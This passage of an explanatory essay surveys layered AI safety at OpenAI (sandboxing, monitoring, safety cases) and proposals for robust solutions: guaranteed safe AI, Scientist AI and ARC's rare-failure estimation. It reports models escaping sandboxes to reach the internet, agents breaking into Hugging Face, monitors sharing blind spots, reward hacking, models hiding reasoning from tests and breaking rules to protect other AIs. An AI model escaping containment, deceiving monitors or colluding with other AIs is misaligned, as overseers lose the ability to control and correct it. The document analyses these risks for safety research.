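OpenAI relies on these layers to different degrees at each of three stages. During research, it is least sure that a model is aligned, so it depends most on sandboxing and monitoring. It now trains its leading models in restricted sandboxes on virtual machines without live internet access, and a further barrier cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape or to contact agents they should be isolated from.

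The second stage is internal deployment, when OpenAI's employees use the model for practical work. The model may then have access to the wider internet and the company's messages and code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A sandbox tight enough for research would prevent much of this work, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level safeguards and live monitoring. The last stage is external deployment, when people and organisations outside the company can use the model. Alignment and system-level safeguards again matter more than they did during research.

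This shift makes sense only if the evidence for alignment grows stronger before OpenAI loosens the sandbox restrictions. Otherwise, a model that had only behaved well during tests would move to a setting with fewer barriers, where it could do more damage. The company therefore requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

Some of the new measures are more independent of one another than the old ones. IT之家 describes a "Control Room" that can stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI built it into the system that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research project having its own way to shut down. The monitoring system is less independent. It starts with probes of a model's internal activity, then other AI models review the model's reasoning and actions, and AI agents investigate the full record. If those models share blind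 spots with the one they are monitoring, the later checks will add less protection than they seem to.

On 20 September a model in training got past the new stack's network isolation and reached the internet. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. Defence in depth is supposed to work this way, with one layer catching another's failure. In July, by contrast, agents had been reaching the internet for three days before they broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not stop them. The September case is encouraging, but the model got only limited access, and one success is little evidence of how often the monitors would miss an escape.

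### Judging the whole stack

Testing each layer separately does not show whether the layers are enough together. Since September, OpenAI has used safety cases to address that question. A safety case normally supports a decision to deploy a system, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. OpenAI wants to apply the idea earlier, because a model can do harm before deployment. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) on a leading model.

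The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the guidelines, which cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers should remove faulty tasks from the training data and avoid rewarding a model for cheating. They should keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity and test the sandbox with models from the same training run. If a monitor detects serious misbehaviour, it should page a member of staff and pause the run automatically. That last rule would partly correct the failure of June, when an alert had no effect until people decided how to respond.

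OpenAI recommends hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model. This protects the independence of monitoring from alignment training, because the graders cannot score the reasoning that monitors read.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines are mostly a list of good practices and do not cover internal or external deployment. Anthropic set a more demanding goal in safety case sketches it published in 2024. Ideally, a safety case would set an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system. For a layered system, that limit would depend on how often the later layers fail when earlier ones have already failed, and a list of practices cannot provide those rates.

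For now, OpenAI judges at each stage whether the combined protections suit the model's capabilities and access. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. In November OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work is meant to complement the safety cases.

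Apollo's assignment, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, shows how much of such a case can depend on one layer. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because the absence of recorded attempts is weak evidence if the monitors could not have detected one. The second has a similar weakness, since a model that could hide its reasoning might also hide its aims from a test.

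OpenAI seems to accept that monitoring is central. It has proposed shared industry standards that would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass set capability levels. For the first level, it wants the criteria to focus on how well people can monitor a model, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

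Some researchers doubt that the assessors will see enough to check such claims. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access is very narrow (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. The limits matter because several of the failures before July were in what staff noticed, whom they told and what they decided, and model tests alone would not reveal such failures. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees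 only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

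## What could a single robust solution be?

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concluded that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. But its filters, sandboxes and monitors were not designed to keep people safe on their own. Three research programmes aim for something closer to a standalone solution. One would prove that an AI system's actions stay within safe limits. Another would build a highly intelligent system that has no goals. A third would calculate how often a model will do something catastrophic, even if that happens too rarely for tests to find.

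### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave a common name to several proposals for AI systems that come with a mathematical guarantee of safety. They object that testing can find failures but can't rule them out. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day. The paper also argues for theory using bridges, the example Millidge used to argue for redundancy. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers understood bridges better, the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade.

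A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI itself:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines, also in mathematics, which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks the AI, or each of its outputs, against the specification, using the world model to work out the effects.

No output reaches the outside world unless the verifier approves it. The AI could therefore be a huge neural network that nobody understands, trained by any method. The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system will always meet the specification. A weaker one is an upper limit on the probability that it won't. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of that limit, if it converges on the right answer as the verifier gets more computing power.

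Finding such a proof can be extremely hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can easily check one. People can therefore let an AI search for the proof and trust only the program that checks it.

### A water tank with a proof

As an illustration, suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a water tank. The world model is

x′ = x + u − d

where x is the water level in centimetres, u is the amount the pump adds in the next minute, d is the amount customers draw off, and x′ is the level afterwards. The designers assume that d is always between 0 and 5. Their specification is that the level must stay between 20 and 80.

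The verifier can't know what d will be, so it checks the two extremes. If customers draw off nothing, the new level will be x + u, which must not exceed 80. If they draw off 5, it will be x + u − 5, which must be at least 20. The verifier therefore accepts the AI's choice of u only if

25 ≤ x + u ≤ 80

If the choice fails this test, a simple backup rule takes over. It adds 5 when the level is below 50 and nothing otherwise, which always passes the test. From a level between 20 and 50, adding 5 brings x + u to between 25 and 55. From a level between 50 and 80, adding nothing leaves it there. So if the tank starts within its limits, it will be within them a minute later, and by the same reasoning after every following minute. This holds however bad the AI's choices are, even if it is trying to cause a flood.

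The proof no longer applies to the real tank when one of its assumptions is false, even though the mathematics is still correct. If a pipe bursts and 12 centimetres drain away in a minute, a level of 22 falls to 15 despite the backup rule. If the sensor sticks at 40, the pump can go on adding water until the tank overflows. Someone who hacks the pump's computer can bypass the verifier. The specification also covers only the water level, so a system that filled the tank with contaminated water would pass.

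Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the world model weaken a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the tank's model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each minute. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the formula guarantees only a 59 per cent chance of a year without a violation. To guarantee 99.9 per cent, the designers would need a model whose chance of being wrong each minute is less than about two in a billion. The real chance of a year without a violation may be much higher than the guaranteed one, since a wrong model need not lead to a flood, but the proof can't establish that.

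Designers can make the proof more robust by using narrower limits to allow for small sensor errors, and by watching for signs that the world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring, along with a backup that can bring the system to a safe state. Switching the system off is not always safe, for example when the AI is driving a car. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, so the verifier has fewer steps to cover.

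### What the specification leaves out

The tank's specification took one line, but for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, the designers would need a mathematical definition of harm and a world model detailed enough to predict the effects of each piece of advice. They could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs.

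Using a measurable substitute for harm brings back the problem of Goodharting. For example, a system that has to keep complaints about its medical advice below a limit might do so by discouraging patients from complaining. The better a system is at planning, the more accurate the specification has to be.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that many useful specifications are narrow, such as one for a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. They add that safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. Engineers can state that a car must not hit a pedestrian even if they can't define, pixel by pixel, what a pedestrian looks like. They also suggest that more capable AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two specifications conflict.

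They also point out that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to the claim that testing or monitoring avoids the problem, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are true. Other methods have an advantage here because a human reviewer, unlike a verifier, may recognise a harm that nobody thought to define.

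Some critics also doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model, because the world is too complex. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most loss-of-control scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans. To do that, they argue, the AI must be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible. But the AI's own model might be an opaque neural network that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that there may be a trade-off between a model's accuracy and how well humans can understand it, particularly for models of people.

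Their remedy is to model a person as a set of possible behaviours and require the system to be safe for all of them. The water tank's verifier does this with customers, who may draw off anything from 0 to 5. This works for the tank because a pipe limits what customers can do to it. A person who receives advice can do almost anything with it, so a strict verifier might block nearly all advice.

Even when a proof about software is correct, the software can fail because of the machine that runs it. Hackers have compromised some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. One proposal is to verify the processors, memory and sensors too, and to build them so that they reveal any tampering.

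### ARIA's change of plan

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that David Dalrymple launched at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, teams would have tried the gatekeeper on problems such as running energy networks and clinical trials.

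ARIA has since given up much of that plan. In 2025 it cancelled an £18 million award for developing the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the necessary capabilities would probably arrive without ARIA's help. The agency moved the money into open-source tools that AI systems can use to write mathematical models and proofs.

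Nora Ammann later succeeded Dalrymple as director. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, she judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it had hoped companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but that this had proved wrong. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents.

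There is good evidence that formal verification can protect software. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes an American military programme that ran from 2012 to 2017 and produced verified flight-control software, including some for a crewed helicopter. Expert hackers could not break the software. But verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years.

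AI is reducing the work this takes. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark with more than 12,000 specifications, on which ordinary AI models produced verified code for 82 per cent of tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) used AI to prove cryptographic code from real products correct. A program checks every proof, but the specification could still contain a mistake, as could the translation of the code into a form suitable for proofs.

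These achievements would be useful against agents like those of July 2026. A verified sandbox might have contained them if its specification had covered the routes they took. But proving something about a sandbox is much easier than proving something about everything an AI might do once people let it out to work. Progress in formal methods also does not automatically make AI safer. The newsletter *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that the venture capital flowing into the field will not improve AI security unless people direct the work at real AI problems.

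### Scientist AI

A proof would constrain an AI system whatever its goals were. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) instead proposes building a system without goals. Unlike the AI told to fetch coffee, such a system would have no preference about how events turn out, so it would have no reason to avoid being switched off.

Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and its affordances, meaning the actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. The designers of the Scientist AI would make it as intelligent as possible but limit its goal pursuit and affordances. It would explain observations and estimate probabilities, as an ideal scientist might.

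According to LawZero, the Montreal organisation developing the system, the developers first rewrite the training data to separate facts from what people say about them. For instance, "this drug is safe" might become "the manufacturer wrote that this drug is safe". The system can then learn why people make false or self-serving claims without learning to make them itself. One component, a generator, proposes ideas, and a neutral estimator checks them. The whole system answers questions with probabilities.

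Training must also be "consequence invariant", which means that the system gets no feedback about what its answers cause. Otherwise, it could learn to influence events. Suppose it predicts that a bank will fail, and the bank fails because customers hear the prediction and withdraw their money. If training rewarded that prediction for coming true, the system might learn to make more self-fulfilling predictions.

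*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) turns this into a mathematical condition. Training is consequence invariant if shuffling the events that follow the system's predictions, with everything else unchanged, would not change how training updates the system.

The guarantee has two main parts. First, Bengio and colleagues design the training so that its single best solution is the correct set of probabilities, given the data. The system should get closer to that solution as computing power grows, so the guarantee is fully reliable only in the limit. Second, the 2026 paper adds a safety theorem, which depends on an assumption about how training selects among possible predictors. Consequence invariance makes the assumption plausible, because the effects of the system's answers give training no direct signal for choosing dangerous ones, but it doesn't rule out an indirect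 route.

People could use the Scientist AI for research, or as a guardrail on other AI systems. For example, if an agent proposed installing a software update, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the update would cause serious harm. A separate mechanism would block the update if that probability was too high.

The limit would have to be extremely low. Suppose a company allows any action with an estimated chance of catastrophe below one in a billion, and its agents take a million actions a day. If every action's risk were just below the limit, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 31 per cent. The guardrail must therefore be accurate about very small probabilities, which are hard to check because the events almost never happen.

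### Could a predictor acquire goals?

Critics can object that a system designed without goals may still have them. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe planning as a kind of reasoning that predicts which sequence of actions will work best. A system that reasons well enough to answer any question therefore already has much of what an agent needs.

A person could deliberately use the Scientist AI to pursue a goal by asking it what to do, doing it, reporting the result, and asking again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say that preventing it will take technical guardrails, security and law. So even a perfect Scientist AI would not by itself make the risk of misuse negligible.

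The accidental case is harder to judge. Much training data was written by people with goals, and a system that learns to imitate them may pick up their drives. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that this could explain why some current models break safety rules to protect other AI systems. Rewriting the training data is meant to keep systems from picking up such drives. Nobody will know how well it works until researchers have tried it on large models, and even then they will have to check for hidden goals with the same imperfect tests they use on other systems.

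Limiting the actions available to an AI helps less than it might seem to, because giving an answer is also an action. Bengio and colleagues note that even a sandboxed AI can affect the world through the people it communicates with. A predictor with a slight preference about the future could bias a few important answers without its users noticing.

These objections don't show that a Scientist AI would develop goals, and there is less reason to expect them in it than in a model trained with rewards for completing tasks. But the design's safety depends on how training turns out, which the designers can influence but not yet verify. By late 2026 the project had produced theory and was working on components. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which would be essential for training and evaluating core parts of the system at scale.

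### Estimating failures too rare to test for

The third programme accepts ordinary neural networks and tries to work out what they will do. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit led by Paul Christiano, runs it. ARC expects today's training methods to cause severe misalignment if developers scale them up far enough. In November 2026, the introduction to Christiano's lectures, by Christiano and Wiblin, described ARC's work as a "theoretical backup plan" in case current methods fail completely.

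ARC is concerned with failures that tests are unlikely to reveal. Suppose a model does something catastrophic in response to one request in a trillion. A developer who ran a billion random tests would have a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. But if people then sent the model a trillion requests, the developer should expect about one catastrophe.

For some systems, the rate of such failures can be calculated without observing any. For example, a program might simulate 40 coin tosses and misbehave only if they all come up heads. Random testing would need about a trillion runs to find the fault, but someone who read the program could see that the probability is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion.

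Nobody can read a large neural network like that. In Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, ARC proposes to let an algorithm do the reading. If M(x) is the model's output for an input x, and C scores that output as 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't, the failure rate is the average value of

C(M(x))

over all the inputs the model might receive. Researchers would first find an explanation of the network's structure and write it in a formal language. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would then use the explanation to estimate the average. Most research on the inner workings of neural networks aims for a partial understanding that people can follow. ARC wants a full one that a computer can use.

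The programme depends on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. As *Low probability estimation* describes it, whenever people can estimate a quantity by random sampling, there should be a "mechanistic" method that uses the structure of the system to estimate it at least as well. If ARC can find such methods and they also work for events too rare to sample, developers could measure the risk from a model directly.

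The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the full plan to build an estimator of how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. If everything works as ARC hopes, the same tools would also reveal deception and reward hacking during training.

The result would be an estimate rather than a proof that nothing can go wrong, though ARC has described its approach as combining interpretability and formal verification. Like guaranteed safe AI, the approach needs a specification, because somebody has to define C. A dangerous output, such as a computer program with a hidden flaw, can also look harmless, so ARC's plan includes an optional further tool that would check whether an output looks good for the right reasons.

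A failure rate also depends on which inputs we choose to average over. A low rate on ordinary requests gives little assurance against an attacker who searches for a request that causes a failure.

Training a model to lower the estimate creates another danger. If the estimator is wrong about some networks, training may lead towards those networks, just as training a model to pass an alignment test can teach it to fool the test. ARC wants an estimator that stays accurate under such training, which is much harder than being accurate about networks that nobody has trained against it.

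So far, ARC has worked on much simpler problems. It found that methods that use a model's internals could beat naive sampling at estimating low probabilities, then turned to the theory of small networks with random connections. It also reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling on certain problems involving random products, and it has launched a public contest to improve its estimates for small random networks. Random networks have not been trained, so success on them would not show whether the methods work on a model with goals and knowledge.

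*ARC's research agenda*, a review by a mathematician moving into AI safety, describes the mathematics as solid but its value for safety as unclear. The reviewer discloses that ARC had turned them down for a training programme. Christiano is more hopeful in *Returning to ARC*, where he calls the work "an ambitious bet" on the core difficulties of alignment and says he is excited about its chances.

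### Would developers use it?

The safety tax could keep developers from using any of these solutions. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars. They expect competition between companies and between countries to favour systems that act more independently, the opposite of a Scientist AI. Dung and Mai count this high safety tax among Scientist AI's failure modes.

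Using a Scientist AI as a guardrail would require less of a sacrifice, because developers could keep their agents. The only drawbacks for them would be the extra checking and the useful actions the guardrail blocks by mistake. But this also gives up part of the original advantage, because powerful agents would again be able to cause a catastrophe if the guardrail failed. Bengio and colleagues also hope that governments will agree more easily on rules against dangerous AI if safer systems offer many of the same benefits.

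Dalrymple and colleagues expect guaranteed safe AI to become cheaper with use, because developers can reuse specifications and verification methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these cost £100 million to develop and each new system then costs £1 million to verify. If thorough testing costs £10 million per system, verification becomes cheaper overall from the twelfth system. But the first company to develop them would pay the £100 million, and its competitors could benefit without paying. This is a reason for public agencies such as ARIA to fund the early work.

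The tax includes lost usefulness as well as money, because a verifier has to block every action it can't prove safe, including harmless ones. This hardly matters for a water pump, but it could rule out most of the job for an AI that is supposed to run a company. ARIA's experience also suggests that developers won't accept a gatekeeper just because someone has shown that one is possible. The agency changed course partly because international agreement seemed unlikely, before anyone had a general gatekeeper to offer.

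ARC may find it easier to persuade developers, because its tools would apply to the kinds of model they already build. It hopes the tax will be "manageable". The size of the tax is very uncertain, because nobody has yet produced a full explanation of a leading model, and developers might need to update such an explanation throughout training.

### A robust solution or a strong layer?

All three candidates could also be used as layers. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend defence in depth and describe their approach as part of a portfolio. *AI Safety* presents Scientist AI as a source of predictions within a system that also has independent verification and operational controls. ARC's estimator could be added to the half-dozen bumpers in Bowman's loop.

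The standard for a useful layer is far lower than for a single solution. A guardrail that caught 90 per cent of the harmful actions that a company's other protections miss would be well worth having, but if it were the company's only protection, catching 90 per cent of all harmful actions would be far too few.

Some of these candidates might also fail for different reasons than the usual layers do. For example, a verified sandbox could still contain a model whose alignment training had failed completely. A Scientist AI is less clearly independent, because it would also be a trained model and might share blind spots with the agents it checks, as current models do with one another.

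The two strategies still differ in what a developer does when the strong measure is missing. A company that treats a verifier as one more layer might release a powerful agent before the verifier is ready and rely on its other protections. Someone who thinks those protections can't contain such an agent would not build it until the verifier worked.

They also differ in how useful they are unfinished. A proof about a firewall or a better estimate of a rare failure can make an existing stack of defences safer now. Neither is much help to someone who needs a guarantee about everything a superintelligence might do. ARIA's turn from a general gatekeeper to verified software was a choice of work that can be useful even if nobody completes the larger project.

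## Can any one solution make the risk negligible?

A single robust solution would have to keep the risk from a superintelligence negligible without help from other safeguards. There are good reasons to set that standard, but anyone who claims to have met it also has to show that their solution does.

### Why the standard is so high

People usually make technology safer by learning from accidents, as when engineers change a plane's design after investigators find the cause of a crash. Nobody could learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, considers even a 1 to 2 per cent chance of such a catastrophe far too high to tolerate if people can do anything about it. He wrote this in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president.

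One way to judge a risk is to multiply its probability by the number of people it could kill. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) does this for disasters that might destroy the Earth. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 83 million certain deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance is at least as bad as 8,300. These figures leave out future generations, whose loss may well be the greatest harm.

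Small risks also add up over successive generations of AI systems. If each generation has an independent 1 per cent risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure in twenty generations is about 18 per cent. To keep the total below 1 per cent, the risk per generation would have to be about 0.05 per cent for twenty generations, or 0.001 per cent for a thousand.

In *AI Survival Stories*, a paper on how humanity might survive powerful AI, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) add that small risks accumulate unless they are perfectly correlated. Perfect correlation could favour a single solution. Suppose every generation relies on the same kind of proof, and the 1 per cent is the chance that the whole method rests on a mistake. The method then either works for all twenty generations or fails early, and the total risk stays at 1 per cent. By contrast, the risk that a human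 supervisor misses a warning recurs with every system. In practice, some of a proof's risk would recur too, because a more capable system might break an assumption that held for weaker ones.

Cappelen and colleagues also expect safety to fall behind sometimes, even if AI helps with safety research. One sufficiently dangerous generation can make the total risk high even if all the others are well protected. In an invented example, if nineteen generations each carry a risk of 0.01 per cent and one carries a risk of 20 per cent, the total risk is about 20 per cent.

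A critic might object that if tiny chances of enormous harm count for so much, they would rule out almost anything, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply works while the risk is around 1 per cent, but it is much weaker once the risk falls to one in a billion, which is roughly the yearly probability that Ord and colleagues cite for a large asteroid impact. At some point, reducing the risk further stops being worth the delay, particularly since advanced AI might help prevent other catastrophes.

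### The first critical attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers will have to get one system right without a rehearsal. In the passage that Adler quotes from their book, they describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers will at some point build an AI on the far side of that gap.
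2. If such an AI tries to kill everyone, it will succeed, so nobody gets a second attempt.
3. Developers can safely test their methods only on weaker systems.
4. Success on weaker systems does not show that the methods will work on the stronger one.

If all four are true, the methods have to work the first time, in conditions where nobody has tried them. Adler compares this to landing a spacecraft on Mars, except that a space agency can pay for another spacecraft if the first is lost.

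The fourth premise depends on how much the two kinds of system differ. MIRI's *The Problem* says that many of superintelligence's alignment problems do not naturally appear in AI weak enough to be safe. A system with no chance of taking over cannot show what it would do if it had one, just as a cashier who has never been alone with the till has not shown whether they would steal from it.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but denies that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, sees no clear reason to expect a clean break between AI that people can safely study and the first AI that could defeat them. Without such a break, methods that developers improve with each generation of AI may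 keep working.

Kraus also questions the second premise, because intelligence is not the same as power and a hostile AI might face billions of people and many other capable AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those other systems on humanity's side. Kraus thinks that aligning them well enough to prevent widespread collusion may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

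Adler points out that detecting a misaligned system early and switching it off would give developers extra attempts only if the detection and shutdown worked on the first attempt that matters. He feels it should be possible to add some robustness this way, but he would not want to bet on it with so much at stake. Developers can at least rehearse detection on systems they have deliberately misaligned, as Bowman recommends, although those systems would still be weaker than the critical one.

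An illustration shows how much practice can achieve. Suppose that work on weaker systems has cut the chance of catastrophe to 0.1 per cent, provided that the critical system resembles them. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance that it differs in some important way, and that the methods then fail half the time. The total risk is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 per cent. More practice of the same kind can reduce only the first term, which is already small. Someone who agrees with Kraus might put the chance of an important difference at 1 per cent instead of 10. The total would then be 0.6 per cent, which is much better but still not negligible. To get lower, developers need a reason to trust their methods that does not depend on the resemblance, such as a proof.

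### The chance that the argument is wrong

A proof can also be wrong, or prove something slightly different from what people need. Ord and colleagues point out that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if their argument is sound. If X is the disaster, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A means that it is flawed, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

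As an illustration, take an argument that puts the risk from an AI system at one in a million. Suppose that there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk is 10 per cent if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

The total risk is about one in a thousand, a thousand times the calculated figure of one in a million. Almost all of it comes from the possible flaw, so reducing the calculated risk to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

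When a calculated probability is extremely low, uncertainty about the calculation is more likely to raise the risk than to lower it, because almost any other value is higher. In an example from Ord and colleagues, this uncertainty raises an estimate of one in a billion to about one in a million. They accept that their own reasoning may be wrong too, but someone who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it is wrong should still arrive at about one in ten million.

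Studies of published research give some idea of how often experts make mistakes. One statistical model suggested that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The share of flawed papers would be higher, since many never need retracting. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors. People writing an AI safety case would presumably check their work more carefully, but they would also be working in a much younger field.

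The risk that remains if the argument is flawed, P(X | ¬A), is even harder to estimate, and people disagree about it far more. If it is 0.01 per cent, the total risk in the illustration is about two in a million. If it is 90 per cent, as someone who expects superintelligence to be deadly by default might estimate, the total is almost 1 per cent. With that estimate, the total would come near the calculated figure only if the chance of a flaw were roughly one in a million.

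Particle physics provides a real example. Before physicists started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, some people worried that it might produce a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. It relied on evidence from cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars we see. Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in the argument. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

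The safety case had a gap. Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people could not have observed anything else. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a serious danger. But for five years the experts had relied on an argument that did not fully support its conclusion.

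Ord and colleagues sort errors into three kinds. The calculation may be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The model may leave something out. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the explosion was equivalent to 15 million tonnes of TNT instead of the 4 to 8 million they predicted. Finally, the background theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew about radioactivity, which generates additional heat.

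If an AI system has a mathematical proof of safety, a program that checks the proof can almost eliminate calculation errors, but it does not test whether the world model or the theory behind it is adequate. Suppose the theory has a 99.9 per cent chance of being adequate, the model has a 98 per cent chance of being adequate if the theory is, and the calculation has a 99 per cent chance of being correct. The chance of some flaw is then 3.1 per cent. A perfect proof checker would reduce it to 2.1 per cent.

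Safety engineers similarly distinguish between a claim and the confidence it deserves. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright argue in *Confidence* that a proper risk assessment must quantify both. A developer who says only that the risk is below one in a million has left out the level of confidence in that claim, which may matter more.

### Fallible people and hardware

Cappelen and colleagues raise a more practical doubt. They describe four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers may keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people may ban the research needed to make it so. If extremely powerful AI does appear, its goals may not lead it to destroy humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would. The four work like slices of Swiss cheese, since humanity survives if any one of them succeeds. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working when the ones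 before it have failed, the risk of destruction is 6.25 per cent. Even if each has a 90 per cent chance, the risk is one in 10,000.

Their main objection to the fourth way is that safety methods depend on fallible bottlenecks. A human supervisor may miss an attempt to seize a weapons system, or the shutdown switch may not work. The programmers who write the monitoring software also make mistakes. Cappelen and colleagues think the same problem affects attempts to align AI. It would affect a verified gatekeeper too, because people have to write its specification and chips have to run it. If faulty chips let through one dangerous action in ten million, even a flawless proof can't lower that rate.

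This is a strong reason to doubt any claim of perfect safety, but it doesn't show how large the remaining risk is. A broken shutdown switch does harm only if someone needs it, and engineers can install a second one. The demand for near-perfection also arises partly because Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years. A method that was good enough for fifty years might give people time to find a better one.

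The objection also does not favour layers over a single solution, because adding layers may not remove the bottleneck. A company's monitors, filters and sandboxes may all run on the same kind of chip, and the same small group of people may be able to switch them all off.

Leonard Dung, Mai's co-author in the study of failure modes, has a different criticism. He argues that humanity might survive in ways not on the list, such as well-aligned AI systems restraining misaligned ones, so the method gives only an upper limit on the risk. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle but doubt that the overestimate is very large.

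### Why a short argument is easier to trust

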